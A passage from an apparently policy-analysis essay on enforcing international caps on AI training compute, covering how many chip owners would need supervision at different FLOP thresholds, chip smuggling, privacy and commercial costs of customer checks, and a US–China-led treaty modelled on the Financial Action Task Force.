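These are worst cases because they assume that people could gather all the leftover chips into clusters of exactly the right size. A more realistic assumption would give the same pattern. The five largest owners have 71% of the chips at every level, but the amount of hardware that regulators can safely miss shrinks tenfold with each step down.

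At 10^27 FLOP, supervising the five largest owners and a few others, such as SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and Huawei, would probably be enough. At 10^26 FLOP, the list would be longer. The 25 largest known sites have about eight owners, or roughly three sites per owner. At that ratio, the projected 100 to 200 clusters above 13,000 H100e would have 30 to 65 owners. The true number may be higher, since smaller owners often have only one site, but a national regulator could still know all of them by name.

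Smuggling makes this approach less reliable at lower caps. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China is about 3.3% of the stock, which is within the tolerable share at 10^27 FLOP but five times the tolerable share at 10^26. The excess may not matter much at 10^26, because a smuggler would have to gather 13,000 H100e in one place, and a site of that size is usually visible from above. At 10^24 FLOP, the smuggled chips could support about 5,000 runs in ordinary rooms.

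A developer can reach 10^23 FLOP with two second-hand servers. Supervising cloud companies would still make evasion less convenient, because a developer would have to buy chips instead of renting them, but many companies and universities can afford two servers. A cap at this level would need a complete registry of old chips and reliable controls in new ones, neither of which exists.

### Costs to privacy and commerce

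Banks and other financial companies spent about $274 billion worldwide in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime, according to a survey that Egan and Heim cite. Customer checks on AI developers would be much cheaper at 10^26 FLOP, because they would apply only to companies spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run. At 10^23 FLOP, the scheme would start to resemble banking, with forms and identity checks for thousands of ordinary customers.

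Stricter checks could also drive customers to countries with looser rules, which would hurt American cloud companies without reducing training. The checks would give the largest cloud companies more power over their rivals, because Amazon and Google both develop models and would decide whether a competitor's training run looked suspicious enough to report.

Billing records reveal less than code or data, but they can show when a company is about to launch a large project. Foreign customers have reason to worry about who might see these records. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the American government ordered Microsoft under its surveillance powers to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked. Confidential computing could ease the problem by hiding a customer's data from the cloud company while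 the chip issues a signed statement about the work. Nvidia's H100 has the basic feature, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested it for checking training runs.

### A core of the United States and China

A few states could stand in for many in the same way. The United States and China host about 82% of AI computing power, and their companies design nearly all the chips. Scher and colleagues would give the two countries control of the treaty's executive council, with room to add others later.

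Scher and colleagues argue that neither a pause by one country nor a deal between the United States and China would last without wider enforcement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A joint ban would therefore need other states to take part, but Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join if the two countries offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and threatened sanctions against states that refused.

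International rules on money laundering grew from a small group, the G7 countries, which founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set common standards. The task force now lists countries with weak controls and asks its members to apply extra checks to them. Egan and Heim suggest a similar body for AI computing. They think the United States could ultimately enforce the body's standards by withholding chips, but they recommend starting with diplomacy.

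Relations between the United States and China are the most obvious obstacle. American policy is to keep computing power from China, and the November rule on remote access extended that policy. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that chip exports were in dispute and Senate Democrats were pressing President Trump over China when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. Under the draft treaty, the United States would give up its lead in AI and admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres. Scher and colleagues list the lost lead and the risk of leaking secrets among the drawbacks.

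Other governments may object to a system that two rivals control, especially if they are paying for national models to avoid relying on either. Most could accept a cap at 10^26 FLOP without changing what they do, but a cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop several of their own projects.

A low cap would also require other countries to enforce it as well as sign up to it. The 3.6 million H100e outside the two countries at the end of 2025 were enough for 27 runs of 10^27 FLOP or more than 27,000 of 10^24. The United States can restrict new supplies without anyone's consent. The November rule, for example, added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. But only Brazil can search a university basement in São Paulo, and a threat to withhold new chips gives little leverage over an owner who already has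 the 130 needed for a 10^24 run.
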